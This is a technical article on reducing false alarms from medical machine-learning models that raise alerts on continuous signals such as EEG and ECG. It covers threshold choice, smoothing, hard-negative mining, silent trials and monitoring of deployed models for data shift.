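Sun and colleagues say their method is unlikely to help with covariate shift that a change in class frequencies doesn't capture. The same algorithm estimates how often each combination of two labels occurs, such as event and recording device. In a test on chest X-rays, models adapted this way outperformed models trained to ignore the second label. Applying this to a seizure detector would require knowing which device recorded each training segment.

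### Choosing the threshold on continuous recordings

A team that needs only alerts can skip the correction and choose the threshold by replaying labelled continuous recordings from patients in neither the training set nor the final test. The team decides how many false alarms per day the ward can accept, replays the recordings at many thresholds with the full alert rule in place, and takes the lowest threshold that stays within the limit. This also compensates for scores that are generally too high or too low for unknown reasons.

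*LookAroundNet* set its threshold at 0.85 before testing, rather than the usual 0.5, because higher thresholds improved F1 and reduced false positives on its validation recordings. Nagaraj and colleagues also chose thresholds by F1, but note that other users may prefer a different measure. F1 weights missed events and false alarms equally, which few wards would accept for a dangerous heart rhythm.

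The search for an alert threshold should use its finest steps near 1. After balanced training, model outputs from 0.99 to 1 correspond to corrected probabilities from 6% to 100%, so a search in steps of 0.01 can skip all the useful thresholds. Searching in equal steps of log-odds avoids this.

Moving the threshold always trades false alarms against missed events, as with the two versions of S4Seizure in the SzCORE competition. A threshold chosen on a handful of events may reflect one or two unusual patients. *LookAroundNet* cites a method by Temko and colleagues that adjusts the threshold to the average of the preceding ten minutes of non-seizure EEG. This could suit patients with unusual background EEG, but a long seizure that the model missed might be counted as background and make the next one harder to detect.

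### Smoothing, repeated positives and pauses

Isolated false positive windows are the easiest to remove. In *BISeizuRe*, Benfenati, Ingolfsson and colleagues (2024) compared several rules for removing them, using the same trained model on CHB-MIT. The model classified non-overlapping 8-second windows. One rule gave each window the majority label among itself and its two neighbours. Another kept a window positive only if all three were positive. The delays in the table are calculated from the window length.

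| Rule | Seizures detected | False positives per hour | Earliest alert after the first positive window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.6% | 2.81 | Immediately |
| Majority of three | 78.2% | 0.60 | 8 seconds |
| All three | 72.6% | 0.23 | 16 seconds |

Requiring three positive windows removed 92% of the false positives but lowered sensitivity by 11 points. About 5.5 false positives a day remained. The hourly rates are uncertain because Benfenati and colleagues used only files that contained seizures, which leaves out most of the dataset's uneventful hours. They also seem to have chosen each improvement by its results on the same recordings they report, so the final figures probably overstate performance somewhat.

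If an alert needs k positive windows out of the last n, it comes at least k − 1 steps after the first positive window. Averaging scores causes a similar delay unless the first scores are very high. These methods are most likely to miss short events. If a model detects each event window with 95% probability, independently of the others, an event that fills three windows passes the three-window rule 86% of the time. An event that touches only two windows can pass only if a neighbouring window is a false positive. Overlapping windows let shorter events pass, but they make it easier for one brief artefact to produce several positives in a row.

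A pause after each alert removes repeat alerts without delaying the first. The four-hour pause that worked well in Do and colleagues' sepsis study would be far too long for seizures, which can recur within that time. A seizure monitor could instead pause alerts only until the current detection ends, and keep logging later detections for review. The team should count as missed any event that begins during a pause and gets no alert of its own.

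### Withholding alerts when the signal is poor

In many tests, a few recordings cause most of the false alarms. *LookAroundNet* reports that many of its false positives in home EEG came from a small number of recordings, where they clustered in stretches with loose electrodes or other disturbances. On TUH, Peh and colleagues report a median false positive rate of zero, so at least half of the recordings had no false positives. They give the mean as 4.425 an hour in the abstract and 0.425 in the text, but either figure implies that a minority of recordings had many.

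A signal-quality check can find such stretches before the model scores them. It might look for a flat line, an amplitude too large to come from the brain, or one channel that differs sharply from its neighbours. Simple thresholds need no training, but a separate artefact classifier, like the one in the wearable-EEG study described earlier, needs labelled examples.

The check can also suppress the model's output during a real event. According to Peh and colleagues, about 60% of seizures are convulsive. Convulsions add muscle activity to the recording and can loosen electrodes, so the check may reject the signal. If a check rejects only 5% of all recording time but 30% of seizures, sensitivity can't exceed 70%.

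A second sensor makes the check safer. If the ECG is flat but an arterial line shows a pulse, the heart hasn't stopped. If no other sensor shows a pulse, the software should send staff a technical notice that the signal is unreadable, so that someone checks the patient and the electrode. These notices also interrupt staff, so a replay test should count them separately.

A model can also abstain when its score is close to the threshold. This works for signals that resemble both classes in the training data, but an unfamiliar artefact may get an extreme score, in which case the model does not abstain.

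### Checking alarms from an existing monitor

Another option is to run the model only when a bedside monitor raises an alarm, and to use its output to pass or suppress that alarm. The model can be trained on past alarms, so the signals it receives in use resemble its training data. This removes much of the mismatch in base rate and in the kinds of non-events, and it keeps the event at the same place in the window.

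The 2015 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge asked entrants to tell true alarms from false ones for five types of heart-rhythm alarm. The organisers provided 750 labelled records from four hospitals and kept 500 hidden for testing. In the live version of the task, each record contains the five minutes before an alarm, and any true event begins within ten seconds of it. *A contrastive learning approach for ICU false arrhythmia alarm reduction* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lists 291 of the 750 alarms as true, or 39%. In continuous monitoring, by contrast, an event may fill well under 1% of windows.

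Zhou and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the ten seconds before each alarm. Doctors often judge ventricular tachycardia by how the ECG has changed from the patient's usual one, so during training they also compared this segment with a random earlier ten seconds from the same patient. The network learned to represent the two segments similarly if the alarm was false and differently if it was true. It also received the output of an earlier rule-based program.

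On the hidden records, the combined model kept 96% of true alarms and removed 86% of false ones. The rule-based program alone kept 93% and removed 87%, so most of the benefit was available without a neural network. The Challenge score is the number of correct decisions divided by the number of all decisions, with each silenced true alarm counted five times in the denominator. The network scored 60 out of 100 alone, 79 with the rules, and 84 with both the rules and the comparison with earlier signal.

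The mix of true and false alarms still differs between the Challenge and a real unit. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which 88.8% of alarms were false. If the model kept the same accuracy at that rate, it would reduce 1,000 alarms to about 230. Roughly 46% of those would be true, compared with 11% before, but the model would also suppress four or five true alarms.

Other models silence many more true alarms. Ramachandran (2026), in *SigmaMedStat*, tested a network on the last 60 seconds of 498 Challenge records. It removed 85% of false alarms, almost as many as Zhou's model, but also silenced 65 of the 158 true ones. Its accuracy was 76.5%, but its Challenge score, calculated from the published counts, would be only about 50. Lowering the threshold for keeping an alarm would preserve some of the true ones. Abstaining when unsure would help less, because the network was more than 80% confident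 in 85 of its 117 errors. At least 33 of those 85 were silenced true alarms, since it wrongly kept only 52 false ones.

Checking alarms can't find events that the monitor missed. If the monitor catches 90% of events and the model keeps the alarms for 96% of those, staff are alerted to about 86% of all events. Checking alarms also does little for seizures that set off no bedside alarm. A team could use a simple, very sensitive seizure detector as the first stage and train a second model on its detections, but it would have to collect those detections from continuous recordings, much as it would for retraining.

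### Drawing the training segments differently

The easiest way to retrain the model is to use recordings that the team already has. Non-events drawn at random from whole recordings include sleep, meals and nursing care in roughly their real proportions, and the team can draw a new sample on every pass through the data. *LookAroundNet* draws 60,000 new segments for each of its 200 passes, about a third of them entirely free of seizures. An uncommon artefact is much more likely to appear over the whole of training than in one small fixed set.

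Random sampling is safe only if unmarked time is event-free. The *LookAroundNet* team had less confidence in the labels of its home recordings away from marked seizures, so it kept only the hours that contained a seizure. With 1,099 seizures in 589 days, this left at most about 46 days and discarded over 90% of the recordings. The discarded hours probably included many of the artefacts that later caused false positives at home, though the team didn't test a version that kept those hours.

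Moving events within the window also needs no new labels. If an event lasts from time a to time b, the window has length W, and a positive segment must contain at least m seconds of the event, the team can draw the segment's start uniformly between a − W + m and b − m. For a 40-second seizure, a 60-second window and a minimum of 10 seconds, the start ranges from 50 seconds before the seizure begins to 30 seconds after. The training data then includes segments that contain only the beginning or end of a seizure, as some windows will when the model runs on continuous data.

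*LookAroundNet* uses random start times and deliberately samples segments that are only partly seizure. It labels a 16-second segment as seizure only if more than half of it is, so seizures shorter than eight seconds are never labelled as seizure. About 15% of seizures in the TUH test set are that short. The team didn't compare random positions with centred ones, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Requiring less overlap may bring earlier alerts but also more false ones, because a few seconds of seizure can look like ordinary background.

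### Mining hard negatives

Random sampling spends most of its examples on signals the model already classifies correctly. Hard-negative mining looks for the others:

1. Train a first model on the labelled events and random non-events.
2. Run it over the continuous recordings of the training patients.
3. Collect the detections that match no marked event. Merge neighbouring windows, and limit the number from each patient so that one loose electrode doesn't dominate.
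4. Ask an expert to review them. Relabel missed events as events, set unclear cases aside and keep the rest as hard negatives.
5. Add the hard negatives to the training set and retrain.
6. Choose a new threshold and count false alarms and missed events in separate tuning patients. Repeat from step 2 until the results stop improving.

Step 4 takes the most expert time, and skipping it is dangerous. *LookAroundNet* reports that, on inspection, some of its false positives in home EEG turned out to be real seizures that the reviewers had missed. Mining without review would label such seizures as non-events and train the model to ignore similar ones.

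The problem can grow with each round. Suppose the model's first run produces 200 real false alarms and finds seven unmarked seizures, which make up 3% of the mined examples. If the next round has only 50 real false alarms and the model still finds the seven seizures, they make up 12%.

Mining also distorts the scores, because it selects examples by signal and label together. Suppose a team keeps every event, one in 100 ordinary non-events and every non-event that the first model scored highly. The odds of an event in the training data are then 100 times too high for ordinary signals but about right for confusing ones. Dividing all the odds by 100 would make the score far too low for a seizure that resembles an artefact, so the model would be much less likely to flag it. The team can instead weight each example by the inverse of its chance of selection, or recalibrate the scores on continuous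 recordings.

The strongest evidence for training on hard negatives is the comparison of the spike detector SpikeNet2 with its earlier version. For seizures, *Deep Architectures for Automated Seizure Detection in Scalp EEGs* (2017) reports that most false alarms came from brief slow-wave patterns, which usually occurred between or after seizures. It predicts that training on more varied examples of these patterns could remove many of the errors. Training sets that leave out the minutes after each seizure will contain fewer of these patterns.

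### Weak labels and unlabelled recordings

Routine clinical notes can supply far more training data than experts can label. In *Towards trustworthy seizure onset detection using workflow notes*, Saab, Tang and colleagues (2023) used the notes that technicians, trainees and students type while reviewing EEGs in two hospitals. They applied simple text rules to these notes to label 68,920 hours of EEG, cut into 60-second clips. The notes give only the time when an event started, so the task was to find clips in which a seizure starts.

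A model trained on 16,058 expert-labelled clips had an AUC of 0.733 on an expert-labelled test set, while one trained on about 4.1 million clips labelled from notes had an AUC of 0.856 on the same set. The larger training set was also closer to continuous monitoring, with seizure onsets in 0.6% of its clips compared with 2.5% in the smaller set, but its size probably mattered more.

Saab and colleagues then changed only what the model had to predict. The first version separated seizure onsets from everything else and had a false positive rate of 27% on clips with other abnormalities, compared with 8% on all clips. The second version also had to identify 25 other things mentioned in the notes, such as spikes, slow waves and movement. AUC rose to 0.915 and the overall false positive rate fell to 2%. If the clips don't overlap, false positives fell from about 115 a day to 29. A version with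 only the abnormal classes did about as well, so identifying states such as drowsiness added little.

At the same sensitivity, the version with the extra classes produced about half as many false positives per 24 hours, and this held across several sensitivities and permitted delays. This is a smaller gain than the fall from 8% to 2% suggests, but a fairer measure of what staff would notice. Both versions used the same recordings and expert-labelled test, so the extra classes probably caused the improvement. The method needs notes with exact times and can't correct for seizures that nobody wrote down.

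Self-supervised pretraining uses unlabeled recordings. Benfenati and colleagues adapted a model that had been pretrained on EEG from more than 10,000 patients at Temple University Hospital. In pretraining, the model learned to match hidden stretches of EEG to the right signal, using the EEG around them. The team then trained it to detect seizures in CHB-MIT. Without pretraining, the model found 50% of seizures with 132 false positives an hour, and with pretraining it found 43% with 10 false positives an hour. The loss of sensitivity can't explain such a large fall in false positives, because a detector that flagged windows at random would have dropped only to about 114 an hour for the same loss. Both versions were still unusable on a ward, and most of the gain in sensitivity came from later improvements.

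Pretraining helps when labelled data are scarce, and it exposes the model to signals that a selected training set leaves out. But the labelled segments still determine what the model treats as an event. If none of the labelled non-events contain artefacts, the model may represent artefacts well but misclassify them.

### Longer context

Some signals look like a seizure for a few seconds but not over a minute. *LookAroundNet* classifies a 16-second section using the signal before and after it, much as a doctor scrolls back and forth through a recording. Adding this context improved F1 over a version without it. The gains levelled off at about 128 seconds of context, and on the small Siena dataset longer context did not help further.

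Including context from after the target section delays the output by the length of that context. With 32 seconds on each side, a live alert would come at least 32 seconds after the target section ends. Context placed entirely before the target worked about as well as the other placements, so a live system can use only past signal and avoid this delay. This requires a larger model input and some extra computation.

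The team also averaged the scores of three models that each had 64 seconds of context. The first had it before the target, the second after, and the third split around it. The single model in the table is the third.

| Test data | Sensitivity, single | Sensitivity, three models | False positives per day, single | False positives per day, three models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TUH | 74.2% | 69.2% | 12.7 | 3.4 |
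| Siena | 69.1% | 62.7% | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| SeizeIT1 | 58.5% | 49.0% | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Home recordings (Kvikna) | 47.4% | 38.4% | 6.5 | 2.5 |

Averaging the three models removed between 62% and 76% of the false positives but lowered sensitivity by 5 to 10 points. All the models used the same threshold, so a stricter threshold on one model might have achieved part of this change. F1 improved on all four datasets, which suggests a real gain, but confirming that would require a comparison at equal sensitivity. One of the three models needs 64 seconds of later signal, so this combination suits overnight review better than live alerts.

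Using the order of events within the window may help too. Ramachandran reports an AUC of 0.822 for a network that processes 60 seconds as six consecutive pieces, against 0.641 for one that processes them as a single image. In a separate comparison, however, the single-image version reached 0.778 and the six-piece version 0.811, so most of the gain in the first comparison may come from a weak baseline.

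### Adapting the model to a patient or hospital

Better training segments from other patients may not help a patient whose seizures look different. Some methods use unlabelled data to adapt a model by making the new patient's signals resemble the training signals. *Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines to Enable Efficient Transfer Learning for Seizure Detection* points out that this only aligns the overall distribution of signals. If the same pattern indicates a seizure in one patient and normal activity in another, the model needs labels from the new patient.

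That study adapts a general detector for EEG recorded behind the ear. Let Wₛ be the weights of the general model and W those of the adapted one. Training on the patient's own segments minimises

average error on the patient's segments + μ‖W − Wₛ‖².

The second term penalises distance from the general model. A large μ keeps the adapted model close to the general one, while a small μ makes it depend almost entirely on the patient's data, which may include only a few seizures. The adapted model performed better than both the general model and one trained only on the patient. In the researchers' earlier work, ordinary fine-tuning of the general model had not beaten the patient-only model. The new method also needs about a hundredth as many parameters as an older method based on the same idea, which matters for a small wearable device.

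Benfenati and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on the target patient and measured how much other patients' data helped. Training first on all the other CHB-MIT patients, along with filtering the signal, raised sensitivity from 55% to 69% and lowered false positives from 12.4 to 7.0 an hour.

Adapting a model to a patient requires labelled seizures from that patient. Someone with epilepsy who wears a monitor for months can supply them, but a newly admitted intensive care patient can't. Adapting the model to one kind of seizure may also make it worse at detecting another kind in the same person. For patients without labelled seizures, a hospital can at least adapt the model to its own equipment.

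Vavaroutas and colleagues adapt ECG models with a small labelled set from the new setting. They choose how many layers of the network to retrain by measuring how far the new signals lie from the original ones, and they retrain fewer layers, not more, when the distance is larger. The method improved accuracy by up to 7% and precision by up to 12.9% over the best alternatives, but these figures come from labelled datasets and don't measure false alarms per day. The distance depends only on the signals, so it can't detect a change in what a given signal means.

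### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Try first | If that isn't enough | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Events rarer than in training | Prior correction, or a threshold chosen by replay | Retraining with more non-events | The ranking of windows stays the same |
| Isolated false positive windows | Several positive windows per alert | Longer context | Late alerts and missed short events |
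| Repeated alerts for one episode | A short pause | Merging nearby detections | A second event during the pause |
| Loose electrodes and lost signal | A quality check with a technical notice | Artefacts as training examples | Silence during a real event |
| Monitor alarms that are mostly false | A model that checks each alarm | More labelled alarms, or a second sensor | Silenced true alarms |
| Non-events missing from training | Random segments from whole recordings | Hard-negative mining or extra classes | Unmarked events labelled as non-events |
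| Events always centred in training | Random start times | A shorter target section | Unclear labels at the edges |
| Too few patients or events | Labels from routine notes | Pretraining, then more expert labels | Events missing from the notes |
| A patient unlike those in training | A threshold for that patient | Adaptation with the patient's own events | Too few labelled events |

The team should test any fix on continuous recordings that were not used for training, mining hard negatives or choosing settings. This requires separate groups of patients for training, tuning and testing. If someone changes the model to remove false alarms found in the test recordings, the next test needs new recordings. The team should run the old and new versions, each with its complete alert rules, on the same recordings and compare them at the same sensitivity. Even a small change needs this test, because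 training on hard negatives alters the model's scores and can make the old alert threshold wrong.

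## Silent trials and monitoring in use

A model that does well in replay may still fail on a ward, because the live signal can arrive late, with gaps, or in a different form from the stored copy. In a silent trial, the finished model scores current patients on the live signal, but the staff who treat them don't see its output. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, describe the lack of such local evidence as a major gap in medical AI.

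*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported measures such as AUC and precision, but far fewer checked the model's output against what was happening to the patient. In February 2026, Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reported that silent trials still had no formal guidelines, although the CANAIRI project was developing some.

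### Running a silent trial

For a model that raises alerts from a continuous signal, a silent trial could follow these steps:

1. Lock the model. The team fixes the software version, threshold, smoothing and alert rule before the first patient. If it changes any of them, the count starts again.

2. Get approval. In the United States, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, a silent phase typically qualifies for expedited ethics review, but the review board must also decide whether the system is a medical device. The plan should also say what a reviewer does on finding an untreated seizure in a recent recording.

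3. Log enough to reproduce every alert. The SickKids system stored each score with its time and bed. A system meant for alerts should also store the signal itself, the result of any quality check, the software version, the time the signal arrived and the time at which the alert would have sounded.

4. Check the feed. In the first week, the team runs the stored copy of the signal through the replay software and compares the scores with the live ones. If they differ, the fault lies in the live processing, and there is no point in judging the model yet.

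5. Review alerts and quiet time. Experts who aren't treating the patients label the alerts, mixed with random clips from time without alerts, as in the sampled review described for replay tests. If there are too many alerts, they label a random sample.

6. Continue until there are enough events. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 10 percentage points, a team needs about 35 events. On a 20-bed ward with one event per 50 patient-days, that takes about three months, and longer if several events come from the same patient.

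7. Apply a decision rule written before the trial.

The decision rule should use the whole confidence interval around each result. Suppose the team requires a sensitivity above 75% and fewer than two false alarms per patient-day. If the model finds 32 of 35 events, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is about 78% to 97%. The whole interval is above 75%, so the model meets the sensitivity requirement.

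| Result at the planned end | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| Both intervals lie entirely within the limits | Launch on one ward |
| At least one interval includes its limit, and neither lies entirely beyond | Extend the trial |
| Either interval lies entirely beyond its limit | Stop, correct the model and start a new silent trial |

A team can stop the silent trial early if the feed loses much of the signal or false alarms are already far above the limit. Good results in the first few weeks don't justify an early launch, since a handful of easy events could explain them.

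*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds several checks for a silent phase, including delays, missing data and how often the model is used on patients it was not designed for. For a seizure detector, such patients might be newborns or people with part of the skull removed.

### What silent trials have found

*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a silent trial at Stanford of 12 models that predict whether a laboratory test will give an abnormal result. The trial ran from 11 January to 15 February 2023. Each time a doctor signed an order for one of the tests, the software saved a prediction and later matched it to the result. All 12 models had AUCs 0.01 to 0.08 lower than on stored records. The AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.71 for sodium and from 0.80 to 0.79 for calcium.

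Corbin and colleagues suggest that the data had changed since training, that some items in the research database weren't available live, and that the software matched some items imperfectly between the two sources. Only the first is a change in the patients or their care, and replaying the research database would not have revealed the other two. They recommend basing the final launch decision on the silent trial. Their cloud computing cost less than $300, although staff time must have cost far more.

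*The silent trial* reports a much larger drop for a model that reads kidney ultrasound scans. Its AUC was 0.90 on stored data but 0.50 on live data, no better than chance. After the team changed the model, its AUC was 0.85 on data from the first silent trial and 0.91 in a second trial. The 0.91 is better evidence because the team had probably used what it learned from the first trial to make the changes.

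Unlike these two trials, the SickKids run used continuous signals, and it covered every bed in the unit. It showed that the software could process the live signal at scale, through admissions, discharges and disconnected lines. But when Nagaraj and colleagues reported the run, they hadn't finished comparing the software's output with bedside observation.

That comparison used a convenience sample, meaning that observers watched when it was practical. If they mostly worked on weekday mornings, the comparison would be weak evidence about nights, when other staff may handle the lines differently. A random schedule of observation periods would avoid this problem.

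Nagaraj and colleagues report over 1,900 accesses in January 2024, but the published total of 25,000 events over about four months averages more than 6,000 a month. The January figure may cover only some types of access, since the team used it to estimate how much documentation time the system could save nurses. A routine monthly count of events per patient-day would reveal such a discrepancy early.

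Silent trials vary in length. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial with 1,052 admissions, which the researchers summarised month by month. The number of events matters more than the number of months, but a longer trial can include more seasons, staff changes and equipment updates.

A silent trial can't measure how staff respond to alerts or whether patients benefit. Staff may ignore a correct alert or give a patient unnecessary treatment. Measuring these effects requires showing the alerts to some staff, ideally in a randomised trial.

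### Six layers of monitoring

After launch, a team can monitor the model in layers, from the raw signal to missed events.

| Layer | What to measure | Expert labels needed? | A change might mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal quality and missing data | Share of monitored time that is missing or rejected, for each patient | No | Electrodes that loosen more often |
| Input distributions | Amplitude, frequency content and heart rate, for each patient | No | A new filter setting on the monitor |
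| Score distributions | Median and highest 1% of scores, for each patient | No | Ordinary background that looks more like an event |
| Alert rate | Alerts per patient-day of scored signal | No | More artefacts, or more real events |
| Reviewed precision | Share of a random sample of alerts that experts confirm | Yes | More false alarms |
| Missed events | Events found in random samples of time without alerts | Yes | Lower sensitivity |

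The first four layers can give a warning within hours or days, but none of them measures accuracy. The denominator of the alert rate should include only time that the model scored. If the feed fails for half of each day, alerts per day of admission may halve, which looks like an improvement.

Labels arrive more slowly. If experts review 50 alerts a month and confirm 40% of them, the 95% confidence interval for precision extends about 14 percentage points either side. Pooling three months of reviews narrows this to about 8 points, so a modest fall in precision takes a long time to confirm. Missed events take even more work to count (see the section on replay tests). Many hospitals will have to settle for a larger review once or twice a year.

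No single measure is enough to monitor a model in use. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury on older records from two German hospitals and tested them on later years. The AUC didn't change significantly for any of the models, but the match between predicted and actual risk did change for delirium and sepsis. The alert rate didn't surge during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the models remained about as useful for decisions as before.

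The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it can stay the same while every score rises. With a fixed threshold, higher scores mean more alerts. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues cite a sepsis model whose alert rate more than doubled during the pandemic, and the hospital then shut it down.

### Choosing the reference

All of these measures need a baseline, and the training segments are usually the wrong one. If half of the training segments contain an event but only 0.07% of live windows do, the model's scores on the two will differ greatly from the first day onward. A monitoring system that compares them will constantly signal a shift, so staff will stop paying attention to it and a new fault will be hard to notice.

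Comparing live data with the training segments once, before launch, shows which kinds of signal were rare or absent in training. Routine monitoring should instead compare live data with continuous data on which the team has accepted the model's performance, usually from the silent trial. A difference then means that something has changed since those data were collected.

"Accepted" must mean that experts reviewed both the alerts and the periods without alerts. If the model missed half of all seizures during the silent trial and nobody checked for missed seizures, monitoring will show stable performance as long as the model keeps missing half.

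The reference also has to cover ordinary variation. At SickKids, line access dropped over the winter holidays as patient numbers fell, and it was more frequent in beds for sicker patients. Comparing December with November could therefore signal a shift even though the model and the sensors were working normally. Comparing similar beds, and the same season once a year of data is available, reduces this problem.

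The team should keep the original reference even if it also compares each week with the previous month. A rolling comparison reveals sudden changes, but if precision falls by one percentage point a month, each week will look much like the month before it.

### Why neighbouring windows break standard tests

Most tests for a change between two sets of data assume that the examples are independent. Neighbouring windows from one patient are not. A simple way to describe their similarity is a first-order autoregressive model, in which each score depends on the one before it plus random noise. If ρ is the correlation between neighbouring scores, then n windows carry roughly as much information about the average score as

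n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent windows. A day of non-overlapping 10-second windows gives n = 8,640. With ρ = 0.95, they are worth only about 220 independent windows.

The true standard error of the day's average is about six times what a standard test assumes. A test designed to falsely report a change 5% of the time would do so on about 75% of days when nothing had changed. Overlapping windows make this worse because they share part of their signal.

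Even 220 is probably too optimistic. In the autoregressive model, the correlation falls to almost zero within 20 minutes, but a patient with an unusual EEG has one all week, so ten thousand windows from each of three patients provide very little information about the next patient.

A safer method is to calculate one number for each patient, such as the median score, and compare these numbers between the two periods. With 30 patients in the reference period and 30 in the new period, the team can shuffle the labels "reference" and "new" among all 60 patients many times and recalculate the difference between the groups each time. If few of the shuffled differences are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Patients who appear in both periods need to be handled separately in the analysis.

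The team should also look at the size of a difference, because with enough patients even a trivial change becomes statistically significant. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that measures how far two distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It is designed for tables of data, so a team would first have to summarise its waveforms. The number of tests also matters, because twenty tests a week at the 5% level produce one false signal a week on average.

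### A control chart for the alert rate

A control chart plots a measure over time with limits that it should rarely cross unless something has changed. Suppose a 20-bed ward has an accepted average of 2 alerts per patient-day. In one week it collects 140 patient-days. If alerts occurred independently at the same rate for everyone, the usual limits would be

2 ± 3 × √(2/140),

or about 1.6 to 2.4.

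On many wards, a few patients cause most of the alerts. In this example, each patient stays for the whole week. A typical patient has 1 alert a day, but each bed has a 5% chance of having a "noisy" patient with 21 alerts a day, so the average is still 2 per bed per day. The table gives the chance of each kind of week when nothing unusual is happening with the model, the patients or the equipment.

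| Noisy patients that week | Chance | Average alerts per patient-day | Outside 1.6 to 2.4? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 36% | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 38% | 2 | No |
| 2 | 19% | 3 | Yes |
| 3 or more | 8% | 4 or more | Yes |

The chart would signal a problem in about 62% of ordinary weeks. Limits that account for the noisy patients run from 0 to about 5, which is too wide to be useful. If every typical patient's alert rate doubled from 1 a day to 2, the ward's average would rise only to about 3.

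Two separate charts work better. The first plots the median patient's alert rate, which one or two noisy patients barely affect. Its limits would be roughly 0.7 to 1.3, so a doubling would be obvious in the first week. The second counts noisy patients. Four or more would occur by chance in fewer than 2% of weeks, so four is a reasonable threshold for investigation. This chart should count a patient who stays for three weeks only once, or it will record one loose electrode as three separate problems.

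Small, lasting changes call for a chart that adds up deviations. Fernández-Narro and colleagues mention two methods for streams of data, the Page–Hinkley test and the cumulative sum. For the cumulative sum, the team subtracts the accepted rate of 1 and a small allowance of 0.05 from each week's median alert rate, then adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. If the median rises to 1.2, which would usually stay within the limits of the ordinary chart, the total grows by 0.15 a week and passes a limit of 0.4 in the third week.

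### Detecting harmful change without labels

Because labels are slow and expensive to obtain, researchers have tried to detect a loss of accuracy from unlabelled data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used data from 143,049 patients on general medical wards in seven Toronto hospitals. Once a day, a recurrent network predicted whether each patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The monitoring method compared the distribution of the network's outputs on newer data with that on a reference set.

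The method detected no shift when two hospitals made a seemingly important change, introducing a more sensitive version of the troponin blood test for heart damage. At another hospital, changes in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests did produce shifts, and the model became less accurate for several groups of patients. A long comparison period can dilute a short change, much as a long window dilutes a short event. The method found no shift for the pandemic period as a whole, but comparing 14 days at a time revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

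Subasri and colleagues then simulated updating the model between March 2019 and August 2020. Updates triggered by a detected shift did better than updates at fixed intervals or none at all. However, the reported 0.44 improvement in AUC over the fixed model is hard to believe. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the fixed model's AUC would have been at most 0.56, yet they report AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for that model in the diagnostic groups they describe. They also seem to have chosen the update settings using data from the same 18 months, which would favour the updated model.

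Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, tried to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Their method, D3M, is based on disagreement between slightly different versions of the model. It trains the model's last layer to produce a range of plausible outputs for each input instead of a single one. By sampling from this range, the software creates K alternative sets of predictions for a batch of m inputs. For each set k, it calculates the share of inputs on which the alternative prediction ŷ differs from the model's usual prediction ȳ:

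Dₖ = (number of inputs with ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ) / m.

D3M keeps the largest of the K values. Before launch, the software repeats this for many batches of held-out data, which shows how large the maximum normally gets. In use, it raises a flag when the maximum for a new batch is higher than, say, 90% of those reference values. The idea is that plausible versions of a model disagree most on inputs where the training data gave little guidance. D3M doesn't need the training data after launch, which helps if a hospital isn't allowed to hold another hospital's patient records.

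The table shows how often D3M detected a shift known to reduce accuracy, for three batch sizes. If nothing had changed, it would still have flagged a shift up to 10% of the time.

| Test data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Photographs of everyday objects | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

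The heart disease results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 inputs. An older method, Detectron, detected 82% of the heart disease shifts at that sample size, but it needs the training data and retrains a model for each check.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, using models that again predicted death within two weeks. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M seldom raised a flag. When they trained a model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, accuracy fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the other methods.

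Neither study tested its method on waveforms. Subasri and colleagues averaged each patient's data over 24 hours, and the Toronto records used to test D3M contained no continuous signals. A seizure detector would pose at least two new problems. D3M could flag a batch of fifty consecutive windows merely because they all come from one unusual patient. A batch with one window from each of 50 patients would be closer to what D3M assumes. Also, nearly all windows are easy background, so the versions of the model could agree almost everywhere and still disagree about the few seizures. The team could check high-scoring windows separately, but those are also the most likely to come from a few noisy patients.

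For a model trained on selected segments, D3M's held-out reference batches should also come from accepted continuous data. Otherwise, D3M may start with an inaccurate baseline for normal disagreement.

Both methods, like the distance used to adapt ECG models, depend only on signals and scores, so neither can detect a change in what a signal means. If a hospital adopted a broader definition of a seizure, the model would miss more events under the new definition, but its inputs and outputs would not change.

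### When alerts change the outcome

Treatment can make a correct warning look false, as with the hypotension models. The model's alerts can't prompt that treatment during a silent trial, but they can after launch.

Corbin and colleagues describe models as "victims of their own success" when their measured precision falls because staff prevent the events they predict. Suppose that 40 of every 100 alerts for low blood pressure would be followed by hypotension if nobody acted. If staff treat the patient after 80% of alerts, and treatment prevents three quarters of the episodes that would otherwise occur, it prevents 24 of the 40. Only 16 alerts are then followed by hypotension, so the measured precision falls from 40% to 16%, although the model is as good as before.

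Retraining on these records can make the model worse. The 24 prevented episodes enter the training set as non-events, so the new model learns to score similar signals lower. It then warns staff less often about the kind of patient they had been able to help.

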